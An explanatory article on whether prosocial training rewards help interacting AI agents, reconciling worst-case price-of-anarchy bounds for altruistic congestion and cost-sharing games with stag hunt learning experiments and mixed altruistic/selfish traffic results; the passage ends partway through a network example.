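# Prosocial rewards for AI agents: worst-case equilibrium bounds versus typical learned outcomes

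## What are the two findings, and why do they seem to conflict?

A prosocial reward is a training reward that credits an AI agent for other agents' results as well as its own. Developers consider such rewards for settings where many agents share roads, servers or markets and the choice that is best for each agent can leave the group worse off. Two lines of research on whether these rewards help seem at first to conflict.

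The discouraging result comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, analysed traffic-like games in which delay rises linearly with the number of users. If every agent cares only about its own delay, the group's total delay in the worst stable outcome can be 2.5 times the lowest possible total. If every agent cares about each other agent's delay as much as its own, that ratio rises to 3.

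The encouraging result comes from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, in which Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained agents on games where a risky joint effort gives the highest reward but each agent can choose a safe option with a lower reward. In most of these games, agents whose reward included their partners' rewards reached the good outcome more often than selfish agents.

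Developers of interacting agents have to decide whether to add a prosocial term to the agents' reward. Researchers continue to build such terms. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives learning agents preferences for altruism and fairness to make them cooperate. However, a developer who adds a prosocial term may not be able to keep it in place. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents built on large language models, notes that prosocial methods depend on users or model providers who are willing to apply them, and may not survive real-world incentives.

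### Games and their equilibria

In this literature, a game is a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives every agent a cost for each combination of actions. Suppose two drivers must each pick one of two roads. The wide road takes 2 minutes however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes 1 minute if one driver uses it and 2 minutes if both do.

An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own action. Both drivers taking the narrow road is an equilibrium, because each spends 2 minutes and would also spend 2 after moving to the wide road. Splitting up is an equilibrium too, because the driver on the wide road spends 2 minutes, the driver on the narrow road spends 1, and neither would save time by switching alone.

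The social cost is the sum of all agents' costs. It is 4 minutes when both drivers take the narrow road and 3 minutes, the lowest possible total, when they split. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed the price of anarchy to measure how much a system loses when nobody coordinates it. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, which is 4/3 for the two drivers.

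The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Here it is 1, because splitting up is an equilibrium and also has the lowest total. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues applied the measure to agents who build a network together. A planner who can suggest a starting arrangement but cannot enforce it would care more about this number than about the price of anarchy.

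Theorists usually state the price of anarchy for a whole class of games, as the largest ratio that games in the class can produce. The 2.5 above is such a bound, and it holds for any number of drivers on any network with linear delays. Roughgarden (2015) explains in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that these bounds are appealing because they apply to every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict which one the agents will reach. For the same reason, they don't measure how likely the worst equilibrium is.

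The two-road example is a congestion game, in which agents choose resources whose cost depends on how many agents use them. In a linear congestion game, a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative constants.

In a cost-sharing game, the users of a resource split its fixed cost equally, so each pays less when more of them use it. Suppose two firms each choose between a data line that costs 1 unit and one that costs 2. If both choose the more expensive line, each pays 1. A firm that switched to the cheaper line alone would also pay 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and together they pay twice what they need to.

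### Stag hunts and learning agents

A stag hunt is a game with a good equilibrium that is risky to try alone and a worse one that is safe. It is usually described in payoffs, which are costs with the sign reversed, so higher is better. In the basic version that Peysakhovich and Lerer used, two agents who hunt together get 2 each, and an agent who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent who hunts alone gets less than 1, and the experimenters varied how much less. If that payoff is −2, for example, hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, but both agents prefer hunting together.

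In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to earn more. When there are several agents, each one learns while the others are also changing. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the simplest arrangement, in which every agent treats the others as part of its environment. Two such agents start by acting more or less at random. If one of them hunts alone a few times and loses, it switches to foraging, which lowers the reward its partner can expect from hunting.

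Which equilibrium the pair reaches therefore depends on where it starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends in it. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain the idea with agents who estimate the probability p that their partner will hunt, choose the best response to that estimate, and revise it after seeing what the partner did. With the payoffs above, hunting has an expected payoff of 2p − 2(1 − p) and foraging has a payoff of 1, so an agent hunts when p is above 3/4.

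If both agents start above that threshold, each sees the other hunt, grows more confident and keeps hunting. If both start below it, they forage and never learn what hunting together would have earned them. If the two starting beliefs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the first case covers 1/16 of the starting points and the second covers 9/16. In the remaining 6/16, one agent starts above the threshold and one below, and the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

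A training run is one complete training from one random start. Studies usually report the average over several runs; for one five-player game, Peysakhovich and Lerer averaged 100 runs. An average can be misleading when runs end in different equilibria. If 70 out of 100 pairs learned to hunt, for a payoff of 2, and 30 learned to forage, for a payoff of 1, the mean would be 1.7, which no pair received.

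### One scale for altruism

The two literatures measure concern for others in different units, sometimes under the same letter. A common scale removes the confusion. Let the altruism weight α be how much an agent counts others' costs relative to its own:

perceived cost = own cost + α × (sum of the others' costs)

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and an agent with α = 1 counts everyone equally. Altruistic agents try to lower their perceived cost, so at equilibrium no agent can lower its perceived cost alone. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the social cost as the sum of the actual costs because they wanted to know how the system performs, and drivers' feelings about a 2-minute delay don't change its length.

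In the two-driver example, a weight of α gives each driver a perceived cost of 2 + 2α when both take the narrow road. A driver who moves to the wide road still spends 2 minutes but cuts the other's trip to 1 minute, so the mover's perceived cost falls to 2 + α. Any positive α therefore makes the move worthwhile, which removes the bad equilibrium and leaves only the split. Altruism helps in this game, even though the bound for linear congestion games as a class rises with α.

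Three conversions bring the main sources onto the scale.

Chen and colleagues write perceived cost as (1 − α) × own cost + α × social cost. In congestion and cost-sharing games, social cost is own cost plus others' costs, so perceived cost equals own cost + α × others' costs. Their α is therefore the same as the α used here.

For two agents, Peysakhovich and Lerer weight the agent's own reward by 1 − p and the partner's by p, and they call p the level of prosociality. (They write it as α, and the p here is unrelated to the belief in the previous example.) Dividing both weights by 1 − p does not change which action the agent prefers, and it gives the partner's reward a weight of α = p/(1 − p). A prosociality of 0.5 is therefore α = 1. At a prosociality of 1, the agent ignores its own reward, which no finite α can represent.

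Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, who first derived the bound that rises from 2.5 to 3, defined perceived cost as (1 − ξ) × own cost + ξ × others' costs. Dividing by 1 − ξ gives α = ξ/(1 − ξ), so ξ = ½ corresponds to α = 1. When ξ is above ½, an agent gives others' costs more weight than its own, a case that Chen and colleagues leave out of their model.

Mixing up the scales gives the wrong bound. In terms of α, the bound is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). Someone who put the stag hunt paper's prosociality of 0.5 into this formula as α would get 2.8, but the correct value for those agents is 3.

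Peysakhovich and Lerer's five-player game needs a separate conversion because they combined an agent's reward with the group's average reward. They used the average because the sum would have swamped the agent's own reward. If the two parts have equal weight, the agent's own reward has a total weight of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and each other player's has a weight of 0.1. This gives α = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, which is considerably less altruistic than "prosocial" suggests.

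*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses a similar weight to model language-model agents that nobody designed to be altruistic. Its parameter weighs an agent's own payoff against the total payoff. This parameter matches α only loosely, because the model also penalises distance between the agents' actions and lets the parameter drift during play. When the agents are in symmetrical positions, the parameter tends towards 1 and they come close to maximising the total.

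### Where the findings differ

On the common scale, the headline results compare the same two kinds of agent, so the disagreement does not come from one side having studied stronger altruism. The bound rises from 2.5 to 3 as α goes from 0 to 1, and the two-player stag hunt experiments compare agents with α = 0 to agents with α = 1.

The theorem can apply to learners as well as idealised players, so the use of learners in the experiments does not by itself put them outside its scope. As Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, independent learners that settle on fixed strategies have settled on an equilibrium, which is what the price of anarchy covers. Roughgarden showed that many price-of-anarchy bounds also apply to no-regret learning, in which a learner's average cost ends up no worse than that of the best single fixed action in hindsight. Chen and colleagues extended this to altruistic agents,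 so in a linear congestion game the long-run average social cost of no-regret learners with α = 1 is at most 3 times the optimum.

What does differ is the quantity that each side measured, and the range of cases it measured it over.

| | Price-of-anarchy bound | Stag hunt experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Social cost of the worst equilibrium, relative to the lowest possible | Average result over training runs |
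| Games | Every linear congestion game | A few games with stag hunt features |
| Support | Proof, with an example that reaches the bound | Sample of runs, alongside a proof for simple two-player games |
| Route to the outcome | Any equilibrium, however the agents got there | One training method, from random starting policies |

Peysakhovich and Lerer also prove that, in two-player stag hunts with two actions each, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either agent becomes more prosocial, so the two findings don't divide neatly into theory and experiment. Their theorem is about which equilibrium learners reach, while the theorem about congestion games is about how bad an equilibrium can be.

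The two papers also have no game in common. Neither reports training prosocial agents in the congestion games that produce the ratio of 3, and neither gives a price of anarchy for the grid worlds and adapted version of Pong in which some of the learners played. For a developer whose agents will share servers, the theorem covers a similar system, but the experiments cover rather different ones.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, stress that the price of anarchy does not rise with altruism in every class of games, and they ask which behaviour to expect in reality. They thought the answer might depend on the game's structure, the level of altruism and the kind of equilibrium, but they knew of no systematic real-world study. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, argue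 that the worst equilibria behind tight bounds are unstable, so learning agents might not stay in them.

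## Why can caring about others make the worst equilibrium worse?

In the two-driver game, leaving the crowded road saved time for the driver who stayed, so concern for others was a reason to leave. In other games, it can be a reason to stay, because an agent that leaves a wasteful arrangement may benefit itself while harming everyone else. When all the agents stay for this reason, the group remains in a state that selfish agents would abandon.

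Suppose an agent that moves alone would lower its own cost by S and raise the others' total cost by H. Moving changes its perceived cost by αH − S. A selfish agent moves whenever S is positive, but an altruistic agent stays if αH is at least S. If the move helps the others, H is negative and altruism is a further reason to move.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues describe groups of agents who are all stuck on the wrong resources in *Robust Price of Anarchy for Atomic Games with Altruistic Players*. An altruistic agent may stay because leaving would hurt others. In a congestion game, an agent that leaves can slow down the users of the resources it moves to. In a cost-sharing game, it leaves fewer agents to split the cost of the resource it abandons. Chen and colleagues later say more generally that an altruistic agent accepts more states as stable. That fits the games behind their worst cases,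 but the example of the two drivers shows that it isn't a general rule.

At α = 1, each agent's perceived cost is the social cost, so agents have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. A state is then an equilibrium if no agent can lower the social cost by acting alone. The optimum is always an equilibrium, but a much worse state can be one too if lowering the social cost from there requires two or more agents to move together.

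### A cost-sharing game, step by step

Chen and colleagues analyse a game in which n agents each choose between a cheap resource that costs 1 and an expensive one that costs n/(1 − α), where α is the altruism weight and is below 1. The two firms that shared a data line costing 2, when a line costing 1 was available, were playing the selfish version of this game, with n = 2 and α = 0. The group pays 1, the lowest possible total, if everyone uses the cheap resource, and n/(1 − α) if everyone uses the expensive one.

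1. Each agent pays an equal share of n/(1 − α), which is 1/(1 − α).
2. The other n − 1 agents together pay (n − 1)/(1 − α), so the perceived cost of staying is [1 + α(n − 1)]/(1 − α).
3. An agent that switches alone pays the full price of the cheap resource, which is 1.
4. The others still have to cover the whole n/(1 − α), so the perceived cost of switching is 1 + αn/(1 − α).
5. As a single fraction this is (1 − α + αn)/(1 − α), which equals the perceived cost of staying.

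No agent gains by switching, so the state is an equilibrium. It costs n/(1 − α) times the optimum.

With ten agents and α = 0.5, the expensive resource costs 20 and each agent pays 2. An agent that switched would save 1, but the other nine would together pay 20 instead of 18. Weighted by 0.5, that increase of 2 counts as 1, which cancels the saving. Selfish agents would switch at these prices, and ten of them would stay only if the expensive resource cost at most 10.

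As α approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. Ten fully altruistic agents could go on sharing a resource that costs a million when one that costs 1 would serve them all. They would all prefer to move together, but if one agent switches alone, the group pays for both resources, so the total rises by 1 however much the expensive one costs.

### How single moves give a bound

The example shows that the ratio can reach n/(1 − α). Proving that it never goes higher requires an argument that covers every cost-sharing game. Roughgarden had developed a general method called smoothness for selfish agents, and Chen and colleagues adapted it to altruistic ones.

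Take two joint states, s and s*, and write C(s) and C(s*) for their social costs. Starting from s each time, let one agent i switch to the action it has in s* while the others stay put. Write ownᵢ and othersᵢ for agent i's cost and the others' total cost before the switch, and own′ᵢ and others′ᵢ for the same costs after it. The altruistic game is smooth, with constants λ and μ, if every pair of states satisfies

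Σᵢ [own′ᵢ + α(others′ᵢ − othersᵢ)] ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

The left side is the sum, over all agents, of each agent's cost after its own switch plus α times the harm that switch would do to the others.

Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the optimum. No agent can lower its perceived cost by switching alone, so for each agent

ownᵢ + α × othersᵢ ≤ own′ᵢ + α × others′ᵢ

Moving the others' costs to the right gives

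ownᵢ ≤ own′ᵢ + α(others′ᵢ − othersᵢ)

Adding this up over all agents turns the left side into C(s) and the right side into the left side of the smoothness inequality. Therefore

C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

and, provided that μ is below 1,

C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ)

The equilibrium can cost at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

With α = 0, the inequality is Roughgarden's original one. Chen and colleagues couldn't apply the original directly to perceived costs, because altruistic agents' perceived costs add up to more than the social cost. Their version keeps the social cost on the right and puts the harm to others on the left. They define the robust price of anarchy as the lowest λ/(1 − μ) that the method can give. It also covers agents who choose at random, agents who coordinate on a shared random signal, and no-regret learners.

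For cost-sharing games, the constants are λ = n and μ = α. When an agent switches, the total cost rises by at most the cost of the resources that nobody was using before, which the agent pays alone. The agent's new cost is at most n times its share in the optimum, since at worst it pays alone for something that n agents would have split. Summed over the agents, these new costs are at most nC(s*). The remaining terms on the left side are α times the agents' original costs, which sum to αC(s). The bound is therefore n/(1 − α), and the example reaches it exactly.

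### The worst linear congestion game

Caragiannis and colleagues proved the bound of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) for linear congestion games in 2010. Chen and colleagues observed that the proof was already a smoothness argument, with λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3.

The argument works on one resource at a time. Chen and colleagues first show that it is enough to consider resources whose delay equals their number of users, because any linear game can be rebuilt from such resources without changing anyone's costs, apart from a change of units. Suppose a resource has x users in the equilibrium and y in the optimum. Each of the y agents that would use it in the optimum would pay at most x + 1 there and add at most x to the delay of those already on it. Each of the x current users that leaves would save the remaining users x − 1 in total. The resource therefore contributes at most

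(x + 1)y + αxy − αx(x − 1)

to the left side of the smoothness inequality. For whole numbers x and y, this is never more than λy² + μx². Since the resource adds y² to the cost of the optimum and x² to the cost of the equilibrium, summing over resources completes the proof.

The last two terms account for altruism. The term αxy is the harm to agents on the resources that a mover joins, and αx(x − 1) is the relief to the agents it leaves behind. The relief is larger when agents could move from crowded resources to empty ones, as in the two-driver game. The harm is larger when the resources they would move to are also crowded.

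The two sides are equal when x = 2 and y = 1, and when x = 1 and y = 1. Chen and colleagues give a game with three agents and six resources that has exactly these loads. At α = 1, the delay on each of H1, H2 and H3 is twice its number of users, and the delay on each of G1, G2 and G3 equals its number of users. Each agent has a short option and a long one.

| Agent | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
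| 1 | H1, G1 | H2, H3, G2 |
| 2 | H2, G2 | H3, H1, G3 |
| 3 | H3, G3 | H1, H2, G1 |

If all three agents take their short options, every resource has one user. Each agent's total delay is 2 + 1 = 3, and the combined delay of 9 is the optimum. If all three take their long options, each H resource has two users and a delay of 4, while each G resource has one user and a delay of 1. Each agent's total delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the combined delay is 27.

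If agent 1 alone returns to its short option, H1 has three users and a delay of 6, and G1 has two users and a delay of 2. Agent 1's total delay falls from 9 to 8, so a selfish agent would switch. Agent 2's delay falls by 2 on H3 and rises by 2 on H1, so its total stays at 9. Agent 3's delay falls by 2 on H2 but rises by 2 on H1 and by 1 on G1, so its total rises to 10. The combined delay of all three agents stays at 27, so a fully altruistic agent is indifferent to switching. The same holds for the other two agents, so the state is an equilibrium for fully altruistic agents, and its combined delay is three times the optimum.

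This equilibrium depends on a tie, but a small change to the game breaks the tie in favour of staying. If the delay on the H resources is 1.9 times the number of users instead of twice, an agent that leaves reduces its own delay by 0.9 but adds 1 to the others' total delay. Fully altruistic agents then strictly prefer to stay, and the total delay in this state is about 2.97 times the optimum.

### Where the bound rises and where it falls

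The table compares the bounds for different classes of game when all the agents have the same altruism weight.

| Class of game | Worst equilibrium relative to the optimum | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost-sharing games with n agents | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | no limit |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One resource per agent from a common list, linear delays, no randomising | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
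| The same games when agents may randomise | at least 2 | at least 2 | at least 2 | at least 2 |
| Very many tiny agents, linear delays | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

Caragiannis and colleagues also proved the formula for games with a common list of resources when agents don't randomise. Chen and colleagues added the results for cost sharing, valid utility games and randomising agents. The work on tiny agents goes back to a 2008 paper by Po-An Chen and David Kempe. To Bilò's knowledge, they were the first to study how altruism affects the inefficiency of equilibria (*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, 2013). The known bounds on the best equilibrium fall over the same range of α in both linear congestion and cost-sharing games.

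In a **valid utility game**, agents choose resources to earn payoffs, and the group's welfare depends only on which resources at least one agent has chosen. The more resources are already chosen, the less each additional one adds to welfare, and every agent earns at least what its participation adds to welfare. A typical example is firms choosing where to build facilities. Caring about others in these games means caring about the group's welfare as well as one's own payoff, and the ratio compares the best possible welfare with the welfare at equilibrium.

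Chen and colleagues use a two-agent game to show why altruism makes no difference to the bound. Welfare is the number of different resources in use. Agent 1 must take resource A or resource B and earns 1 either way. Agent 2 can take A or nothing, and earns 1 only if it takes A while agent 1 is on B. Suppose agent 1 is on A and agent 2 takes nothing, for a welfare of 1. Nobody's payoff changes if agent 1 alone switches to B, or if agent 2 alone switches to A. Neither agent therefore gains by moving alone at any altruism weight, although moving together would raise welfare to 2.

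The bound falls when every agent uses exactly one resource and all of them choose from the same list, as jobs do when any job can run on any machine. Whenever the load is badly distributed, some agent could move to a resource where it adds less to the total delay, and a fully altruistic agent makes that move. Chen and colleagues prove that at α = 1 every equilibrium in which agents don't randomise is optimal in these games, even for many nonlinear delay functions.

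The problem returns when agents randomise. Suppose m agents share m identical machines, each with a delay equal to its number of jobs, and each agent picks a machine at random with equal probability. Each agent then expects a delay of 1 + (m − 1)/m, so the expected total delay is 2m − 1, compared with m if each machine had one job. With ten agents, the totals are 19 and 10. No agent can improve on this alone at any altruism weight, because the other agents are equally likely to pick any machine. The ratio of the two totals approaches 2 as m grows, so the benefit of altruism in these games depends on agents not randomising.

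In traffic models with a continuum of drivers, no single driver noticeably affects total delay, so Chen and Kempe applied altruism to the rate at which total delay changes. On a road with load x and delay d(x), a driver's perceived delay is d(x) + αx × d′(x), where d′(x) is the rate at which delay rises with load. The added term is α times the slowdown that a little more traffic would cause for everyone on the road.

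That term is the basis of a toll Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, which charges each user for the delay it imposes on the rest. With tiny agents and well-behaved delays, full altruism works like such a toll and leads to the optimum. The agents in the six-resource game also count their harm to others in full, but they can still end up at three times the optimum because each agent is large. Tiny agents can correct a bad distribution of traffic a little at a time, and each small correction helps. When one of three large agents switches, it changes the load on several resources at once, so the first move out of a bad state may bring no improvement even if later moves would. In the six-resource game, the total stays at 27 when one agent returns to its short option and falls to 21 only when a second agent does the same.

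For delays that aren't linear, Chen and Kempe proved that the ratio with tiny agents is at most 1/α. Chen and colleagues later wrote that polynomial delays can approach this bound. Milchtaich (2021) corrected them in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, showing that the exact bound for polynomial delays with nonnegative coefficients is 1/(α(1 − ln α)). At α = 0.5 that is about 1.18 instead of 2, so moderate altruism gives a stronger guarantee than the older formula suggested.

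These results assume that every agent has the same weight and that agents can't divide their load. The results can fail when weights are unequal. When a few large agents can split their traffic between routes with linear delays, Milchtaich finds that the worst case never gets worse as α rises, and is at most 1/(1 + α) + ½. This bound falls from 1.5 for selfish agents to 1 for fully altruistic ones.

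### Caring too much, or only about some

The bounds in the table stop at α = 1, but training rewards can set α higher. Bilò reports the results of Caragiannis and colleagues for agents who give others more weight than themselves. For α above 1, the price of anarchy of linear congestion games is 2 + α. In games where each agent picks one resource from a common list, it is (3 + α)/4, so the gains from altruism shrink as α rises, and above α = 7/3 the worst case is worse than with selfish agents. Neither class has a finite bound when agents ignore their own costs entirely, like the stag hunt agents at a prosociality of 1.

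Bilò also lets each agent assign a separate weight to every other agent, as long as none exceeds the weight it gives itself. The price of anarchy of linear congestion games is then exactly 17/3, or about 5.67. An earlier analysis had shown only that it was at most 7. It can reach 17/3 even when every weight is 0 or 1, concern is always mutual and each agent uses a single resource.

Caring fully about some agents and not at all about the rest can be nearly twice as bad, in the worst case, as caring fully about everyone. The two altruism terms in the smoothness argument suggest why. An agent may stay on a resource because moving would hurt its friends on other resources, while ignoring the strangers who would benefit if it left. A reward that credits an agent for its own team's results and ignores other teams has this structure. Chen and colleagues mention a related result by Hayrapetyan and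 colleagues, who found that coalitions minimising their members' joint cost can make equilibria in network congestion games worse for all players combined.

### The worst game changes with the altruism weight

At each α, the price of anarchy is the worst ratio among all the games in the class, and different games may produce it at α = 0 and α = 1. The rise from 2.5 to 3 therefore doesn't measure the effect of making the agents in a particular system more altruistic.

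The six-resource example shows how this happens, because Chen and colleagues build a slightly different game for each weight. The delay on the H resources is (1 + β) times the number of users, where β is the weight that the game is built for. An agent that leaves the bad state reduces its own delay by β and adds 1 to the others' total delay, so the state is an equilibrium whenever α is at least β. The total delay in that state is (5 + 4β)/(2 + β) times the optimum. For any smaller α, the optimum is the only equilibrium in which agents don't randomise.

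The next table gives the worst such equilibrium in four separate games, with the bound for the whole class at the bottom.

| Game | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drivers | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Six resources, β = 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Six resources, β = 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Six resources, β = 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All linear congestion games | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |

Altruism improves the first game, leaves the second unchanged and harms the other two. The bottom row still rises because it reports the result for whichever game is worst. Similarly, a falling bound doesn't by itself show that altruism helps in any particular game. The formula for tiny agents with linear delays, for example, comes from a different pair of roads at each α.

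To learn how altruism affects one system, we have to hold the game fixed and change only the weight. Milchtaich does this using comparative statics, which means comparing equilibria before and after a change in one parameter. Milchtaich points out that a single game with finitely many joint states has only finitely many possible social costs. Its ratio can therefore change only in jumps, so the smooth curve from 2.5 to 3 can't describe any one such game.

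The worst equilibrium does get worse in some fixed games. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two agents each use either resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4. With t users, the delays are t + 9 on resource 1, t + 2.5 on resource 2, and 2t + 1 on resources 3 and 4. In the optimum, one agent uses resources 2 and 3, the other uses 2 and 4, and the total delay is 15. In a worse state, one agent has a delay of 10 on resource 1 and the other has a delay of 6 on resources 3 and 4, for a total of 16. The agent on resource 1 could cut its delay to 8.5 by switching to 2 and 3, but this would add 2 to the other agent's delay. If it gives the other agent's delay a weight of α, it stays when 2α is at least 1.5. Only the optimum is an equilibrium when α is below 0.75, but from 0.75 upwards the agents can also settle in the worse state. Its total delay is 1/15 above the optimum, a much smaller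 loss than the class bound might suggest.

Milchtaich also gives two conditions that together ensure more altruism never raises the social cost at equilibrium, for agents who don't randomise and have the same weight α between 0 and 1. First, for any two joint states with different loads, it must be possible to start from one of them and move a single agent so that every resource's load stays within the range between its values in the two states. Second, each additional user of a resource must add at least as much to its total cost as the previous user did. Every equilibrium at a higher α then costs no more than any equilibrium at a lower one, and at α = 1 every equilibrium is optimal. The example with resources 1 to 4 fails the first condition, because any move by one agent changes the load on resource 3 or resource 4, which have one user each in both states.

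For traffic between one origin and one destination, some road layouts guarantee the condition. It holds if every route has at least one road that no other route uses. It also holds for the Wheatstone network, in which a link joins two parallel routes halfway along, and for chains of such networks.

Adding a single road can make an equilibrium suboptimal, even when drivers care about each other's delays. Suppose drivers reach a midpoint by one of two roads and continue to the finish by one of two others. In each half, one road has a delay of t² when t drivers use it, and the other has a delay of 3t. A fifth road runs directly from start to finish and has a delay of 5t. If two drivers each take one t² road and one 3t road, without sharing any, each has a delay of 4. If one of them instead took both t² roads and the other took the direct road, their delays would be 2 and 5, which lowers the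 total from 8 to 7. Both drivers have to change routes to get there, and neither will change alone at any altruism weight from 0 to 1.

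## What changes when only some of the agents are prosocial?

Most of the bounds so far assume that every agent has the same altruism weight, but developers rarely control every agent. If a company gives its self-driving cars a prosocial reward, those cars still share the road with human drivers, who may care only about their own delay. The company needs to know whether the mixed traffic will be worse than the selfish traffic it replaces.

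The price of anarchy doesn't answer this, because it compares each equilibrium with the optimum. Suppose a mixed population ends up 20% above the optimum. That is an improvement if selfish drivers were 30% above it, and a loss if they were already at the optimum. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, proposed a measure called the perversity index, which uses the selfish outcome as the baseline:

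perversity index = (social cost of the worst equilibrium with some altruists) / (social cost of the equilibrium with none), taken at its largest over a class of games

An index of 1 means altruists never raise the social cost in that class, and an index of 1.5 means they can raise it by up to 50%.

Brown and Marden studied tolls like Pigou's. A driver who counts such a toll in full acts like a full altruist, and a driver who ignores it acts selfishly. Brown and Marden found that the best design can depend on which of the two measures is used. When all drivers respond equally to tolls but the planner doesn't know how strongly, the tolls with the best price of anarchy have a perversity index equal to their price of anarchy. The networks where these tolls perform worst would have been less congested without them.

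### A sacrifice that helps nobody

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) constructs the worst cases with only three roads. Suppose 500 fleet cars and 500 human drivers make the same trip, and each car is a negligible part of the traffic. The long road always takes 20 minutes. The main road takes n/50 minutes when n cars use it. The side road always takes 10 minutes, but only human drivers may use it.

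| | Fleet cars | Human drivers | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet is selfish | Main road, 10 minutes | Side road, 10 minutes | 10,000 car-minutes |
| Fleet is altruistic | Long road, 20 minutes | Main road, 10 minutes | 15,000 car-minutes |

With 500 cars on the main road, one more car adds 1/50 of a minute to each of their trips, or 10 minutes in all. An altruistic car adds this delay to its own 10-minute trip and gets 20 minutes, the same as on the long road, so it may switch. Human drivers then move from the side road to the main road until the main road is as slow as before. They gain nothing, and the fleet's trips take twice as long.

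The example relies on ties, but the harm also occurs without them. If the long road takes 19 minutes and the side road takes 11, total travel time rises from 11,000 to 14,500 car-minutes, and the mixed traffic has no better equilibrium.

The altruists go wrong because they judge each move as if everyone else would stay put, but selfish drivers fill the space the altruists leave.

### How large the harm can be

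Brown proved a bound for series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. All traffic has the same origin and destination. A share f of it is fully altruistic (α = 1), and the rest is selfish. Each group may be barred from some routes. Delays are convex, so each additional car slows a road at least as much as the previous one did.

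The bound depends on how steeply delays rise. Let γ be the largest ratio, on any road and at any load, between the delay an altruist perceives and the actual delay. Then

perversity index = 1 + (γ − 1) × min(f, 1 − f)

The three-road network reaches this value for every f and γ. The harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as f approaches 0 or 1.

When altruists are few, Brown derives the bound from a result by Shreyas Sekar and colleagues that altruists never increase the selfish drivers' total delay in these networks. The altruists themselves may accept longer trips, up to γ times the delay that everyone would have if all were selfish. Averaging the two groups gives (1 − f) + fγ. When altruists are the majority, the bound shrinks with the selfish share, because fully altruistic traffic would reach the optimum. In these networks, the fleet therefore bears all the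 extra delay, and its operator could see it in the fleet's own travel times.

If delays are polynomials of degree at most p, γ is at most p + 1 and the peak is 1 + p/2. The next table compares this peak with the price of anarchy for entirely selfish traffic.

| Highest degree of the delays | Perversity index at f = ½ | All-selfish price of anarchy | Altruistic shares for which the index is higher |
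|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 31% to 69% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.15 | 29% to 71% |

Within those ranges, adding altruists to selfish traffic can increase total delay by a larger factor than selfishness alone can ever increase it over the optimum. Brown's title refers to this comparison. The range covers every mix of altruistic and selfish traffic only if delays can be arbitrarily steep. It widens slowly as the degree rises, and even at degree 100 it starts at a share of about 17%.

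Delay on ordinary roads may rise much less steeply with traffic than the degree of the delay formula suggests. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) describes a standard formula in which the delay is the empty-road time multiplied by 1 + 0.15 × (load/capacity)⁴. If every road has enough capacity for all the traffic, γ is only about 1.5 and Brown's bound peaks at about 1.26.

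A weaker prosocial reward can also limit the harm. With α = 0.5, the fleet in the first three-road example would treat the main road as taking 15 minutes and stay there. It would still be willing to leave if the long road took 15 minutes, but the total would then rise by 25% instead of 50%. Hill and Brown look for routing policies that help across many networks and adoption rates in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. Yi and Wei describe the result as a degree of altruism that balances the possible gains against the possible harm.

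### Who can use which roads

In Brown's worst cases, the fleet can't use a road that is open to human drivers. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that if everyone may take any route to the destination, increasing the share of altruists never raises the total delay in a series-parallel network. The proof covers polynomial delays with nonnegative coefficients, including the ones in Brown's examples.

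Brown and Marden had already shown that tolls of this kind do no harm on parallel roads, even if drivers respond to them to different degrees, as long as no driver gives others' delay more weight than their own. If some drivers do, tolls can make congestion worse even on these simple networks.

Open access isn't enough when the network has a cross-link. In an example by Brown and Marden, scaled here to 2,000 cars, drivers can reach the destination through A or through B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the destination each take n/100 minutes when n cars use them. The roads from the start to B and from A to the destination always take 10 minutes each. A link from A to B takes no time, and a separate bypass takes 30 minutes.

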